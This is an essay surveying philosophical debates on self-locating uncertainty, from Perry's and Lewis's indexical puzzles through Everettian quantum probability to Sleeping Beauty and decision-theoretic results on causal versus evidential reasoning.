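Calling the description "incomplete" could mean that it lacks some ordinary fact, such as the colour of the curtains in room 1, from which the woman could work out where she is. It could also mean that the description contains every such fact and lacks only a "you are here" mark.

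### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he is making a mess. Eventually he realises that he is that shopper. Perry argues that we need an indexical to explain why he then stops and sees to his own trolley. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. His belief that the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess can't explain the change, because he believed that all along. The belief that John Perry is making a mess can't explain it either, unless we add that he believes "I am John Perry", which contains an indexical.

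In an earlier paper Perry imagined an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the library at Stanford University. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, and still doesn't know who or where he is. A defender of the 2009 commenter could answer that the books are incomplete. A complete one would record that a man with a bandaged thumb is reading page 212 on the sixth floor at ten past four, and Lingens could recognize himself by looking at his thumb. This answer works whenever the history contains only one person in his situation, as it nearly always does.

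In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that each might see every part of the world equally well, and so be unable to tell which mountain he is looking from. A longer description of the world wouldn't help them, but either god would learn something if he were told which one he is.

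A centred world is a possible world with an individual and a time marked in it. Centred worlds can represent what each god doesn't know, which is which of the two gods he is. Each god has only one possible world left to consider, but it contains two centred worlds he can't rule out, one marking the god on the tallest mountain and one marking the god on the coldest.

The 2009 commenter could accept this but insist that only a centred world is a complete description. The thread contains a similar suggestion, that a world's description need not be identical, character for character, for every agent in it. But each god would then have two complete descriptions that differ only in which god is marked, and he would have the same uncertainty as before, now about which description is his.

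The commenter also argued that if two copies are identical, it doesn't matter which of them is "you". This is true in the vaccine game, but not for the woman who wants $100 for herself.

### Is there anything special about "I"?

Robert Stalnaker thinks we don't need to mark a person in each possible world. In *Indexical Belief* (1981) and later work, he treats ignorance of where one is as ignorance of which possible world is actual. Suppose Lingens can't tell whether he is in the library at Stanford or the one at Harvard. In one possible world, the man thinking this very thought is at Stanford, and in another he is at Harvard. Lingens can't rule out either world, so his ignorance is of the ordinary kind. This approach makes good sense of how people share information in conversation. When a librarian tells Lingens, "You're at Stanford", the two end up sharing one piece of information, even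 though a centred world for her would mark her rather than him.

To explain the gods' uncertainty, Stalnaker needs two worlds that are exactly alike except that the gods have changed places. If we name the gods Castor and Pollux, Castor is on the tallest mountain in one world and on the coldest in the other. Neither god knows which world is actual, so on his account neither is omniscient.

A defender of Lewis can reply that a god might know that Castor is on the tallest mountain and still wonder whether he is Castor. But it is hard to say what this god would know. If he can pick out Castor only as "the god on the tallest mountain", he knows only that the god on the tallest mountain is on the tallest mountain. The disagreement depends on whether worlds can differ only in which individual is which, and many philosophers find such a difference as mysterious as the centre it replaces.

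Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2013), in *The Inessential Indexical*, doubt that indexicals raise any problem of their own. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, because she doesn't realise that they are the same man. Nobody takes this to show that beliefs about superheroes need a special theory. Perry's failure to connect "the shopper with the torn sack" with "I" looks like the same kind of mistake. Ofra Magidor (2015), in *The Myth of the De Se*, also argues that the familiar examples don't establish a special kind of belief about oneself.

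These doubts about how to explain the shopper's ignorance don't remove it. The absent-minded driver still has to consider that he may be at either exit, whether we describe this with centred worlds, ordinary possible worlds or two ways of thinking about one place. The sceptics do challenge the assumption that credences about "me" or "now" need their own rules.

### What time is it now?

No time in a block universe is labeled "now", but most people could still work out what time it is from a complete history. Suppose the woman in the dark room will wake only once tonight. In some possible worlds she wakes at three, and in others at six. When she asks what time it is, she is in effect asking how long she slept, and a doctor watching her through a camera could ask the same thing. If someone gave her the complete history of the night, with its single waking at three, she could tell that it was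 three.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls this kind of uncertainty superficially self-locating, because the possible locations belong to different possible worlds. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the possible locations belong to the same world. The woman's uncertainty would be purely self-locating only if the history contained two wakings, at three and at six, that were exactly alike for her. The doctor would then have nothing left to find out, but the woman would still not know which waking this was.

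The distinction shows that the 2009 objection was largely right. When we don't know where or when we are, we are usually missing ordinary facts that a complete description of the world would supply. The objection fails only where the world's history repeats itself so closely that a person can't distinguish the repetitions by anything in their experience.

Believing in a privileged present wouldn't help the woman. Someone who thinks that only the present exists can say that only one of the two wakings is happening. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, argues that such a person can't spread credences over several times within one state of the world, because that state contains only one time. A block universe contains all times. But in the dark, the woman can't tell which waking is happening, just as she couldn't tell her own position in the block.

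Beliefs also go out of date as time passes, which is different from discovering where one is. Adlam reports that the philosopher Darren Bradley distinguishes the two. A man who watches the hands of a clock reach noon changes his mind about the time because the truth has changed. If he had lost track of time and then looked at his watch, he would discover something that was already true. He can learn about the world from this discovery, just as the woman may revise her opinion of her health when she sees that it is seven and she has slept all night.

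### An experiment with two results

Exact repetitions are rare in daily life, but according to *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026), self-locating uncertainty is everywhere if the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. Almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, would then be about where we are in a branching reality.

In quantum mechanics, the state of a particle can combine several possible measurement results, each with a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. This rule connects the theory to what people observe, and Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds* that experiments have confirmed it, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

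Textbooks usually add that a measurement makes the state collapse at random to one result. In the 1950s the physicist Hugh Everett proposed leaving out the collapse. The state of the universe then follows a deterministic equation, and after a measurement it has a component for every possible result, each containing an experimenter who has recorded that result. Interaction with the surroundings, known as decoherence, keeps the components from noticeably affecting each other. These components are called branches, and a branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude.

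Suppose a physicist, Alice, measures a particle with a device that lights a red or a green lamp. The red branch will have a weight of 0.8 and the green branch 0.2. If the green lamp lights, she has to spend the afternoon on a cold roof. In the morning she decides whether to carry a heavy coat to work. Carrying it has a disutility of 1, and having it on the roof would give her a benefit of 4. If only one lamp will light, the coat's expected benefit is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so she leaves it at home.

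Suppose Alice knows that Everett was right and knows the state of the universe. (Whether she can also know her own decision about the coat is a separate matter.) She then knows that both lamps will light, so it is no longer obvious what the 0.2 is a probability of.

Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, separates three problems that people often treat as one: what probability could consist in when every result occurs, why the probabilities should equal the weights, and how the results we have seen can support the theory. We could accept that Alice is uncertain and still have no reason to think that her credence in green should be 0.2.

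### Uncertain before the measurement

In *Branching and Uncertainty* (2008), Simon Saunders and David Wallace argue that Alice is uncertain in the ordinary way before she measures. They treat a person as a whole four-dimensional history. One such history includes the red lamp and another includes the green lamp, and the two share everything up to the measurement. On this view, there are already two people at the bench in the morning, thinking the same thoughts. Each has exactly one future, and neither knows which lamp they will see. Each has a credence of 0.2 in green and decides to leave the coat at home, just as someone would under ordinary uncertainty.

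Saunders and Wallace promised semantic rules under which our ordinary talk of uncertainty is true. Belnap and Müller, in *Branching with Uncertain Semantics*, couldn't find these rules, either stated or implied. They also object to how Saunders and Wallace treat persons. In their view, Al Gore had several possible life histories, but he never branched. It is true that he might have won the 2000 election if, at some point in his life, a history in which he later wins was still open.

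Belnap and Müller offer Belnap's logic of branching time as a friendly repair, and they recommend starting with impersonal events and leaving persons for later. The logic gives exact rules, but it is less clear that it gives Alice anything to be uncertain about. Moments on different branches of Belnap's trees are alternatives, and he and Müller warn against saying that two of them "occur at the same time", whereas in Everett's theory the red and green lamps both light.

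Wilson gives Alice something to be uncertain about by taking the two Everett worlds to be distinct from the start, with two Alices at two benches who match in every respect until the lamps light. He also treats each world as a possible world, and "actual" as a word like "here". Alice then doesn't know which possible world is hers, much as Stalnaker's gods don't know which world is actual. Wallace had hoped his own account of probability could avoid such metaphysical commitments, but Wilson argues that it can't.

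Ridley also prefers worlds that were never joined, partly because a law of physics shouldn't depend on a theory of personal identity. But Wilson acknowledges that the mathematics fits worlds that were once joined equally well, and he would choose between the two pictures by how useful they are. We can then easily say that Alice is uncertain, but the claim is less impressive, because if we decide for convenience that there were two Alices all along, we have also decided for convenience that Alice was ignorant of something.

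### Caring instead of uncertainty

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2004) denies that Alice is uncertain before the measurement, because Alice knows that one of her successors will see red and another will see green, and there is no further fact about which one she will "really" be. Peter Lewis (2007) similarly argues that an informed observer should expect to become each of her successors.

Greaves replaces probability with a caring measure, the degree to which Alice takes each successor's interests into account. Alice cares about the red successor to degree 0.8 and the green one to degree 0.2. The coat would be a nuisance to both, which counts for 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. Only the green successor would benefit, which counts for 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Alice again leaves the coat at home, but for a different reason. She is certain that one of her successors will be freezing on the roof, and she gives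 that successor's discomfort only a fifth of the weight it would have if this were her only future.

That may seem callous. If Alice cared equally about her two successors, the coat would be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and she would carry it. To explain why this would be a mistake, Greaves relies on an argument that the physicist David Deutsch began and Wallace developed, which derives the branch weights from axioms about rational choice. Ridley replies that physical laws don't depend on what anyone considers rational, so such axioms can't establish one. This objection doesn't affect Greaves's main aim, which is to say how Alice should decide, but it does apply to anyone who wants to use the caring measure to explain why laboratories record the frequencies they do.

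### Uncertain after the measurement

The physicist Lev Vaidman agrees with Greaves that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about in the morning. He thinks she is uncertain later, between the measurement and learning its result. To make this interval longer, he imagines her taking a sleeping pill before the measurement. A machine then moves her to one room if the result is red and to another that looks the same inside if it is green. When she wakes, there is an Alice in each room who can ask which result is hers. Like the gods on their mountains, she can know the whole state of the universe and still not know the answer.

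Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, hold that Alice doesn't need the pill to be uncertain about which Alice she is. Even if she is watching the device, the universe branches slightly before she learns the result. Whether she is uncertain at that moment depends on how we describe it. We can write the state as one Alice with a device that has branched, or as two identical Alices, each with her own device, and the two expressions are mathematically equal. Wallace prefers the first description, under which she isn't yet uncertain, while Sebens and Carroll adopt the second. Vaidman's example is more convincing because its two Alices are in different rooms.

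The philosopher David Albert objects that this uncertainty comes "too late in the game", because people use quantum mechanics to predict results before they happen, and Alice had to decide about the coat in the morning. Vaidman answers that she can act out of concern for her descendants, which brings him close to Greaves. Sebens and Carroll also offer rules for choosing before a measurement. One natural way to connect the later uncertainty to the morning's decision is for Alice to make the choice that both later Alices will approve. Before they know the result, both will have a credence of 0.2 in green and will judge that the coat wasn't worth carrying.

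### Where could the 0.2 come from?

Dividing credence equally among the branches, which would give green 1/2 in the case of the two lamps, goes wrong in an experiment that Sebens and Carroll describe. Alice measures a particle with two equally weighted results, up and down, but doesn't look at the result. If it is up, Bob measures a second particle, which also has two possible results. Before Bob's measurement there are two branches, so Alice's credence in up is 1/2. Afterwards there are three, two of them with up, so her credence rises to 2/3, even though she has learned nothing and nobody has touched her particle. Branches also have no definite number, because the count depends on how finely we describe the state.

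Sebens and Carroll instead derive the weights from the principle that a change to the environment alone shouldn't affect anyone's credences about a local system. They begin with two branches of equal weight. One display shows a heart or a diamond, and a second shows a club or a spade. We can then rewire the second display to swap its symbols.

| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | Heart and club | Diamond and spade |
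| Second display rewired | Heart and spade | Diamond and club |

The argument has three steps:

- The rewiring doesn't affect the first display, so the credence in a heart stays the same. The first branch therefore has the same credence in both rows.
- If we look only at the second display, its overall state is also the same in both rows, so the credence in a spade stays the same. The second branch of the top row therefore has the same credence as the first branch of the bottom row.
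- Both branches of the top row match the first branch of the bottom row, so each has a credence of 1/2.

The second step works only if the weights are equal. If they were 0.8 and 0.2, the rewiring would raise the weight of a spade from 0.2 to 0.8, so we couldn't assume that the credence in a spade stays the same.

We can handle unequal weights with a method from an earlier derivation by the physicist Wojciech Zurek. Suppose something in the environment divides the red branch into four branches with a weight of 0.2 each, without affecting Alice or her lamps. With the green branch, there are now five branches of equal weight, and each gets a credence of 1/5. The red lamp is lit in four of them, so Alice's credence in red is 0.8. By the principle, it must also have been 0.8 before the division.

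Ridley reaches the same figure by spreading credence evenly over the quantum state itself, in which some branches are larger parts of reality than others. But he concedes that the standard theory has no structure that plays this role, and he proposes a time-symmetric version of quantum mechanics that does.

### Does reason fix any of these credences?

Adlam accepts that people can have pure self-locating uncertainty, but argues that no way of assigning credences to it is rationally compelling. The credences only have to obey the rules of probability. When the woman in the dark wonders whether she has slept until three or six, her credences should reflect how long people like her tend to sleep. But when someone copies a person, no process places that person in one body or the other. Once we have described both the original and the copy, there is nothing left for a credence to reflect.

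Adlam considers what would make one assignment better than another, and adapts an example of Albert's. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping woman, destroys the original, and numbers the copies 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year the copies receive food in proportion to their numbers, so they wake with very different body masses. Each must guess her number before learning anything about her size. They are in identical states of mind, so we can suppose they all guess alike. If they guess "one", two of the five are correct, which is the best they can do if every copy counts equally. If copies count in proportion to their mass, "ten" is the better guess, because it is correct for 10/18 of the total mass.

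Counting copies by mass is eccentric, but no experiment would show that it is wrong. The copies' decision about who counts, and how much, determines the best guess. Adlam concludes that in practice a pure self-locating credence works like Greaves's caring measure, including when people bet on their location. Nobody is rationally obliged to care about a group of copies in one particular way.

People can also defend equal credences as the right response to the evidence, apart from any goals. The philosopher Adam Elga argued for them with a man called Al, his duplicate, and a coin that lands heads one time in ten. Both men wake whatever the coin does, with identical experiences. Let *a* be the credence that one is Al. Suppose one of them then hears, "Either the coin landed heads and you are Al, or it landed tails and you are the duplicate." The odds of heads against tails are now

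0.1 × *a* to 0.9 × (1 − *a*)

Elga holds that these odds should equal the coin's odds of 1 to 9. That is true only if *a* equals 1 − *a*, so each man should have had a credence of 1/2 that he was Al.

Adlam replies that the message changes what the man is uncertain about. Before it, he could have been either of two people, whichever way the coin landed. After it, each result leaves only one person he could be, so he is uncertain only about the coin. Adlam agrees with Elga about the odds at that point but denies that we can infer anything from them about the man's earlier credences. The drawback of this reply is that Adlam has to exempt pure cases from the normal expectation that what people would believe on hearing a message fits with what they believed beforehand.

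Another of Adlam's examples shows this drawback more clearly. Suppose there are a thousand observers whom you can't tell apart from yourself. If none of them is a computer simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If exactly one of them is, Adlam's view allows you any credence that you are the simulation, including 0.99. Adlam accepts that your credence could jump from 0 to 0.99, and argues that the certainty in the first case comes from knowing that such experiences are incompatible with being a simulation. Most people would still think the jump is a mistake.

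Adlam's demand for a physical process is still hard for the Everettians to meet. Adlam grants that one could try to show that cases like Alice's are only superficially self-locating, and Wilson's view would do this by treating the branches as possible worlds. But reclassifying them doesn't add a process that puts Alice on one branch instead of the other.

### Can a law simply assign the probabilities?

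In 2026 Adlam and Barandes extended this criticism to every version of Everett's theory. In their example, a jar holds 100 marbles, of which 43 are red. That fraction becomes a probability only when someone picks a marble by a process that ignores colour. In Everett's theory every branch occurs and nothing picks one, so in their view the branch weights never become probabilities.

They also argue that we can't add the Born rule as a separate law, because the theory's basic laws concern the quantum state, and branches and observers emerge from that state. If we derived tables and chairs from chemistry, we couldn't add an axiom that they are yellow, because their colour would also have to follow from the chemistry.

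Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, answers that the probability is about the record a future continuation of Alice has. The probability that a green record will exist is 1. But each later Alice has just one record, and Baxter postulates an objective probability of 0.2 that the record of a future continuation of Alice is green. He doesn't derive this from the rest of the theory. He argues that collapse theories also postulate their probabilities, so it is unfair to demand more of Everett's theory.

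Baxter compares the situation to dealing four aces to four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 probability of getting it. He admits that the players are already different people before the deal, whereas the later Alices all continue one present Alice. Because he rejects the idea that several Alices were present from the start, he can't use the sentence "I will see green with probability 0.2", which suggests that she has a single future. He proposes a new pronoun, "we-I", for a speaker with several futures.

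The odd pronoun is harmless, but the cards come from a shuffled deck, and shuffling is the kind of process that Adlam and Barandes say is missing. A collapse theory also has such a process, since the collapse selects a result. Baxter is right that neither theory explains why its probabilities have the values they do. The two postulates still aren't equal, because a collapse theory also describes what happens when a result with a probability of 0.2 occurs.

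The dispute affects whether experiments can support the theory at all. Suppose Alice gives equal credence to two theories, one in which red has a weight of 0.8 and another in which it has a weight of 0.5. She runs the experiment and sees red. If the weights are probabilities, her credence in the first theory rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25) = 0.62

If they aren't, Alice has learned only that she is on a red branch, and both theories imply that there is one. Adlam holds that such information should leave her credence in each theory at 0.5. Greaves has argued that experimental support doesn't depend on uncertainty before the measurement, and Baxter's postulate would give Alice the usual 0.62. Everettians need results like Alice's to count as evidence, because they believe in the branches on the basis of quantum mechanics' success, and much of the evidence for that success is how often experimenters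 have seen each result.

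## Does the probability of being at a location guide action?

People usually want a credence because it helps them choose. For example, Alice leaves her heavy coat at home because her credence in the green lamp is only 0.2. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai doubted that a credence about one's own location could help in the same way. He traced the difficulty to independence, an axiom of expected utility theory.

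### What independence requires

Under the Axiom of Independence, a person's preference between A and B shouldn't change if each has the same probability, 1 − p, of being replaced by C. For example, someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss between coffee and water to a toss between tea and water. If the toss gives her water, her choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, she would rather have coffee.

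Dai explains why this is reasonable when p is a probability about which possible world is actual. Only one world is actual, so what would have happened in the others shouldn't affect how good this one is. We can therefore work out an act's utility in each world separately and then take a weighted average, as the cook does with her omelet.

When p is a credence about where one is within a single world, both places exist, so what happens at one can change the value of what happens at the other. The interaction may be physical, as in the two-button game, where the first press of Y can use up the prize. Dai's vaccine game shows that the same difficulty can arise from what the agents want, even if nothing passes between the two places.

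### The vaccine game

Neither the original nor her copy knows which she is, and they succeed if at least one of them gets a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one of the two vaccines, A and B, works, and each is equally likely to. If both women press A, or both press B, they succeed with probability 1/2. If both press C, which gives A to the original and B to the copy, they are certain to succeed.

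To calculate expected utility place by place, each woman needs a utility for what a button does to her. But "I get vaccine A" has no fixed utility, because it guarantees success if the other woman gets B and adds nothing if she also gets A.

Dai shows how this conflicts with the axiom, taking p as a woman's credence that she is the original. Independence implies that anyone who has one of these preferences must have the other:

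- A for both women, over B for the original and A for the copy
- A for the original and B for the copy, over B for both women

Both preferences concern only whether the original should get A or B, while the copy's vaccine stays the same. In this game the second preference is correct and the first is a mistake, because two different vaccines are always better than two of the same.

A commenter on Dai's post described the problem in terms of how we list the possibilities. Two women with three buttons each can produce nine combinations. If we assign a utility to each combination, we can express any goal, but every combination involves both women, so it is unclear what the probability of being one of them would apply to. If we instead assign utilities to six separate events, one for each woman and button, we can give each woman's three events a probability. The value of a combination is then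 a sum of two parts and, as with the driver's two filling stations, such sums can't express every goal. The value of "A and A" plus the value of "B and B" must equal the value of "A and B" plus the value of "B and A", so the two mixed combinations can't both be worth more than the two matching ones.

We could use consequences for both women at once, such as "we both get vaccine A". These have definite utilities, but they don't depend on which woman presses the button. If success is worth 1 and a woman has credence p that she is the original, then pressing C is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, so her credence about her location no longer affects the calculation.

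One reader restated the game with two strangers who are in numbered rooms but can't see the numbers. Each presses a button marked "1", "2" or "my room number", and both get $100 if their buttons produce different numbers. The reader asked what was supposed to be interesting about this. Dai replied that the paradox disappears because game theory considers the players' choices together, but that the solution never uses the probability of being in either room. He thought such probabilities would need an "instrumental meaning" within a broader decision theory, and that until they had one, it wasn't clear what people were disputing.

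### Dai's later concession

Years later, another reader compared the vaccine game to a puzzle about a mother who has one car to give away. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. This seems to violate independence, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes should be no better than either. One answer is that the toss isn't simply a mixture of the two gifts, because the child who gets the car has also had the benefit of a fair procedure.

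In his reply, Dai conceded that he had assumed causal decision theory without questioning it. An evidential reasoner treats pressing C as strong evidence that the other woman presses C too. For her, C means either "I get A and she gets B" or "I get B and she gets A". Pressing A or B would lead to neither of these outcomes, so she can prefer C without violating independence.

A causal reasoner considers only what her own button press causes. As Dai described her, she sees C as an even chance of A or B for herself, which is a mixture of the other two buttons. If she strictly prefers C to both, she violates the independence axiom. She could avoid this by counting the fact that someone pressed C as part of the outcome, but Dai considered that too much of a hack. He concluded that this part of his argument was a stronger objection to causal decision theory than to independence, though he thought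 the part about physical interaction might still work.

The reader wasn't sure that a causal reasoner had to see C that way, since she may expect the other woman to press it too. Aumann's test for the absent-minded driver helps because it holds the other choice fixed. If a woman expects the other to press C and presses C herself, they are certain to succeed. If she presses A instead, they are certain to succeed if she is the original, but have only an even chance if she is the copy, because both then get A. With a credence of 1/2 in each, pressing A gives a 3/4 chance of success. Pressing C therefore passes the test, and her credence that she is the original now matters because she used it to calculate the chance of success from pressing A.

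However, a worse policy also passes the test. If both women toss a coin between A and B, they succeed three times out of four. When one woman tosses a coin, they have the same 3/4 chance of success whichever of the three buttons the other presses, so neither has a causal reason to change.

### Sleeping Beauty as a bet

One of Dai's critics argued that the probabilities matter in general and had merely cancelled out in the vaccine game. When Dai asked him to solve the Sleeping Beauty problem, the critic replied that maximising expected utility would easily handle any bet in it, since what happens after heads doesn't interact with what happens after tails.

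In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is or how the coin landed. "Thirders" hold that her credence in heads should then be 1/3, because if someone ran the experiment 100 times, about 50 of the 150 wakings would follow heads. "Halfers" hold that it should stay at 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin.

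Suppose that at each waking she may pay c for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed tails. She buys one ticket after heads and two after tails, so a policy of buying is worth

1/2 × (−c) + 1/2 × 2 × (1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c

Sleeping Beauty should buy a ticket if the price is below 2/3. The highest price she will actually pay depends on her credence and her decision theory. A causal reasoner counts only the ticket she is being offered. An evidential reasoner treats buying now as evidence that she buys at every waking, so she counts two tickets if the coin landed tails.

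| Decision theory | Credence in tails | Value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2/3 | 2/3 − c | 2/3 |
| Evidential | 1/2 | 1/2 × (−c) + 1/2 × 2 × (1 − c) | 2/3 |
| Causal | 1/2 | 1/2 − c | 1/2 |
| Evidential | 2/3 | 1/3 × (−c) + 2/3 × 2 × (1 − c) | 4/5 |

The causal thirder accounts for the second ticket in her credence, and the evidential halfer accounts for it in the stakes. The causal halfer ignores it, so at a price of 0.6 she refuses to buy, although the policy of buying is worth 0.10 per experiment on average. The evidential thirder counts it in both her credence and the stakes, so at a price of 0.75 she buys and loses 0.125 per experiment on average.

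In 2010 R. A. Briggs used examples like this to argue that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. Borchert notes that how plausible each answer to Sleeping Beauty is then depends on one's decision theory.

One argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one by one although together they are certain to lose money. Suppose that on Sunday a bookmaker offers a causal halfer a bet that wins her $16 if the coin lands tails and loses her $15 if it lands heads. She accepts, since her credence in each is 1/2. At every waking he offers a bet that wins her $11 on heads and loses her $10 on tails, and she accepts that too. If the coin lands heads, she ends up with −15 + 11 = −$4. If it lands tails, she takes the second bet twice and ends up with 16 − 20 = −$4.

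The highest price Beauty will pay for a ticket on tails doesn't show her credence in tails, even if we know her decision theory. Suppose the ticket costs c and pays 1 if the coin landed tails, but any sale on Tuesday is void. A causal thirder has a credence of 1/3 in each of the three possible wakings, so buying the ticket is worth 1/3 × (−c) + 1/3 × (1 − c) to her. She will therefore pay up to 1/2, even though her credence in tails is 2/3.

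### What the theorems establish

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer examines a class of such bets he calls additive games, in which the payoffs from separate decisions are added together. He proves that a causal thirder always gets the highest expected payout in these games, as judged beforehand, and that a halfer sometimes doesn't. But he holds that this doesn't necessarily settle which credence is correct.

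The additivity condition excludes the vaccine game and the absent-minded driver. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a weaker result for games in general, extending Piccione and Rubinstein's proof that the best policy always passes the causal test. They showed that if all decisions follow the same policy, that policy passes the test with thirder credences if and only if the slope of its ex ante expected utility isn't positive in the direction of any action.

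As with the driver, the slope matches the causal value of an action, here multiplied by the average number of times the agent faces the decision. A version of Newcomb's problem from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* shows this. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random. On tails it simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The opaque box is therefore full with probability 0.75 for a player who takes one box and 0.25 for a player who takes both. If we raise the amount in the transparent box to $400,000 and leave $1,000,000 at stake in the opaque one, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $650,000.

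A thirder has a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation. If she cares about the real player's money, the causal advantage of taking one box is

1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 = $66,667

The player decides 1.5 times on average, once after heads and twice after tails. Multiplying $66,667 by 1.5 gives $100,000, the difference between the two policies. A halfer has a credence of only 1/4 that she is in the simulation, so she calculates $250,000 − $300,000 = −$50,000, takes both boxes and does worse.

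Evidential theory needs halfer credences here too. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* restates the result that the best policy passes the evidential test with halfer credences, and that every policy that passes this test also passes the causal test with thirder credences. The reverse isn't true in either case, as the paper shows with a game played on a keypad.

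The player presses L, C or R. If she presses L, she forgets doing so and chooses again from the same keys. Pressing R takes her to a second room, where she chooses X or Y without remembering how many keys she has pressed. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, the sequence R, Y pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. Compare three policies:

- "Press C, and X if you reach the second room" earns 0. It passes the causal test, because changing a single press can't produce L, R, X. It fails the evidential test, since tossing a coin between L and R would do better.
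- "Press R, then Y" earns 1 and passes both tests. Changing the policy in only one of the rooms makes it worse.
- "Toss a coin between L and R, then press X" earns 1/2 × 1/2 × 5 = 1.25, which is the most she can get.

### Evidence from a room that looks different

In these results, an evidential reasoner treats her choice as evidence only about decisions she can't distinguish from this one. Conitzer argues that this is too narrow, since someone who makes a choice in a red room will probably make the same one in a similar blue room.

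Suppose a three-sided die determines whether Beauty wakes once in a red room, once in a blue room, or first in the red room and then, after losing her memory, in the blue one. At each waking she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 3 if she wakes only once, and Right pays 2 per waking if she wakes twice. Always choosing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always choosing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 1.33.

When she wakes in the red room, she can rule out the result in which she wakes only in the blue room, which leaves two equally likely results. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because she never wakes in the red room twice. If she takes her choice as evidence of what she does in the blue room, Left is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. She therefore chooses Right, and the same reasoning leads her to choose Right in the blue room.

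Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, uses evidence of this kind to build a set of bets on which evidential halfers and thirders are both sure to lose money. We can do the same with the coloured rooms. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that pays 2.5 if she wakes once and costs her 4.5 if she wakes twice. Its expected value is 2/3 × 2.5 − 1/3 × 4.5 ≈ 0.17, so she accepts. At each waking he offers a bet that costs her 3 if she wakes once and pays 2 if she wakes twice. She also accepts this, by the reasoning that favoured Right. She then loses 0.5 in total whatever the die shows.

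A causal reasoner isn't caught, because she counts only the 2 from the present waking. But coloured clues give her a different problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* mentions twins who play a prisoner's dilemma in shoes of different colours. They think alike, so each does best to adopt a policy of cooperating. A causal reasoner might justify cooperating if she thought she could be the other twin, but she can tell from her shoes that she isn't.

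### How far can the causal approach stretch?

The same paper asks whether some set of location credences would always lead a causal reasoner to accept the best policy, even if the people or predictors who depend on her aren't exact copies. (By "best" it means best on the assumption that choosing a policy is evidence about everything that depends on it.)

Its main example concerns two sisters who have robbed a bank together, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea starts with a utility of 2. She loses 2 if she cooperates with her sister, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates at both of two wakings, between which Theodora loses her memory. In one version, when Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

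1/6 + 2p² − 4/3 p³

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and followed the majority five times out of six. With six simulations and one real Dorothea, a thirder has a credence of 1/7 that she is the real one. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. This policy is worth 2.19 and passes the causal test.

Two other policies also pass the test. One is to always defect, which is worth 2.08. Under that policy, a single simulation that cooperated would be outvoted, so cooperating has a cost and no benefit. The other is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, where the gain from cooperating in a simulation exactly balances the loss from cooperating in reality. It is worth only 1.68, less than any other policy. It passes the test because the slope of a curve is zero at its lowest point as well as at its peak.

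In a second version, Theodora's behaviour follows a square root, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce. The paper therefore introduces "generalised generalised thirding", which weights each possible location by how fast behaviour there changes as the agent's policy changes, and adjusts for the effect her action would have there. The paper proves that the best policy passes the resulting causal test if behaviour's dependence on policy has a slope everywhere and agents randomise independently each time they act.

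If a small change in policy can abruptly change behaviour, there may be no reasonable set of credences about location that recommends the best policy. Suppose a player can take $1 from a table. Two predictors examine her policy in turn, and each approves only if she is certain to leave the dollar. She gets $1,000 unless both disapprove. Her best policy is to leave the dollar, but none of the three decisions, considered alone, gives her a reason to. In her own position, she would gain $1 by taking it. In either predictor's position, she could disapprove without affecting the prize, because the other predictor approves.

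Her choice would matter only if she were the second predictor and the first had already disapproved, which never happens under this policy. The paper's impossibility theorem shows that, for some problems, a causal reasoner cannot accept the best policy under any theory of location credences that meets two conditions. The theory must give no credence to situations that never occur, and it must give some credence to being any exact copy of oneself that might exist.

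### Beliefs, or a way of keeping accounts?

Some people conclude that agents can make decisions without location credences. An updateless agent compares whole policies. To do this, it needs the coin's probability of 1/2 but no credence that today is Monday. Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion with his anthropic decision theory, in which agents in the same position each choose as if deciding for all of them, and what they should do depends on what they care about.

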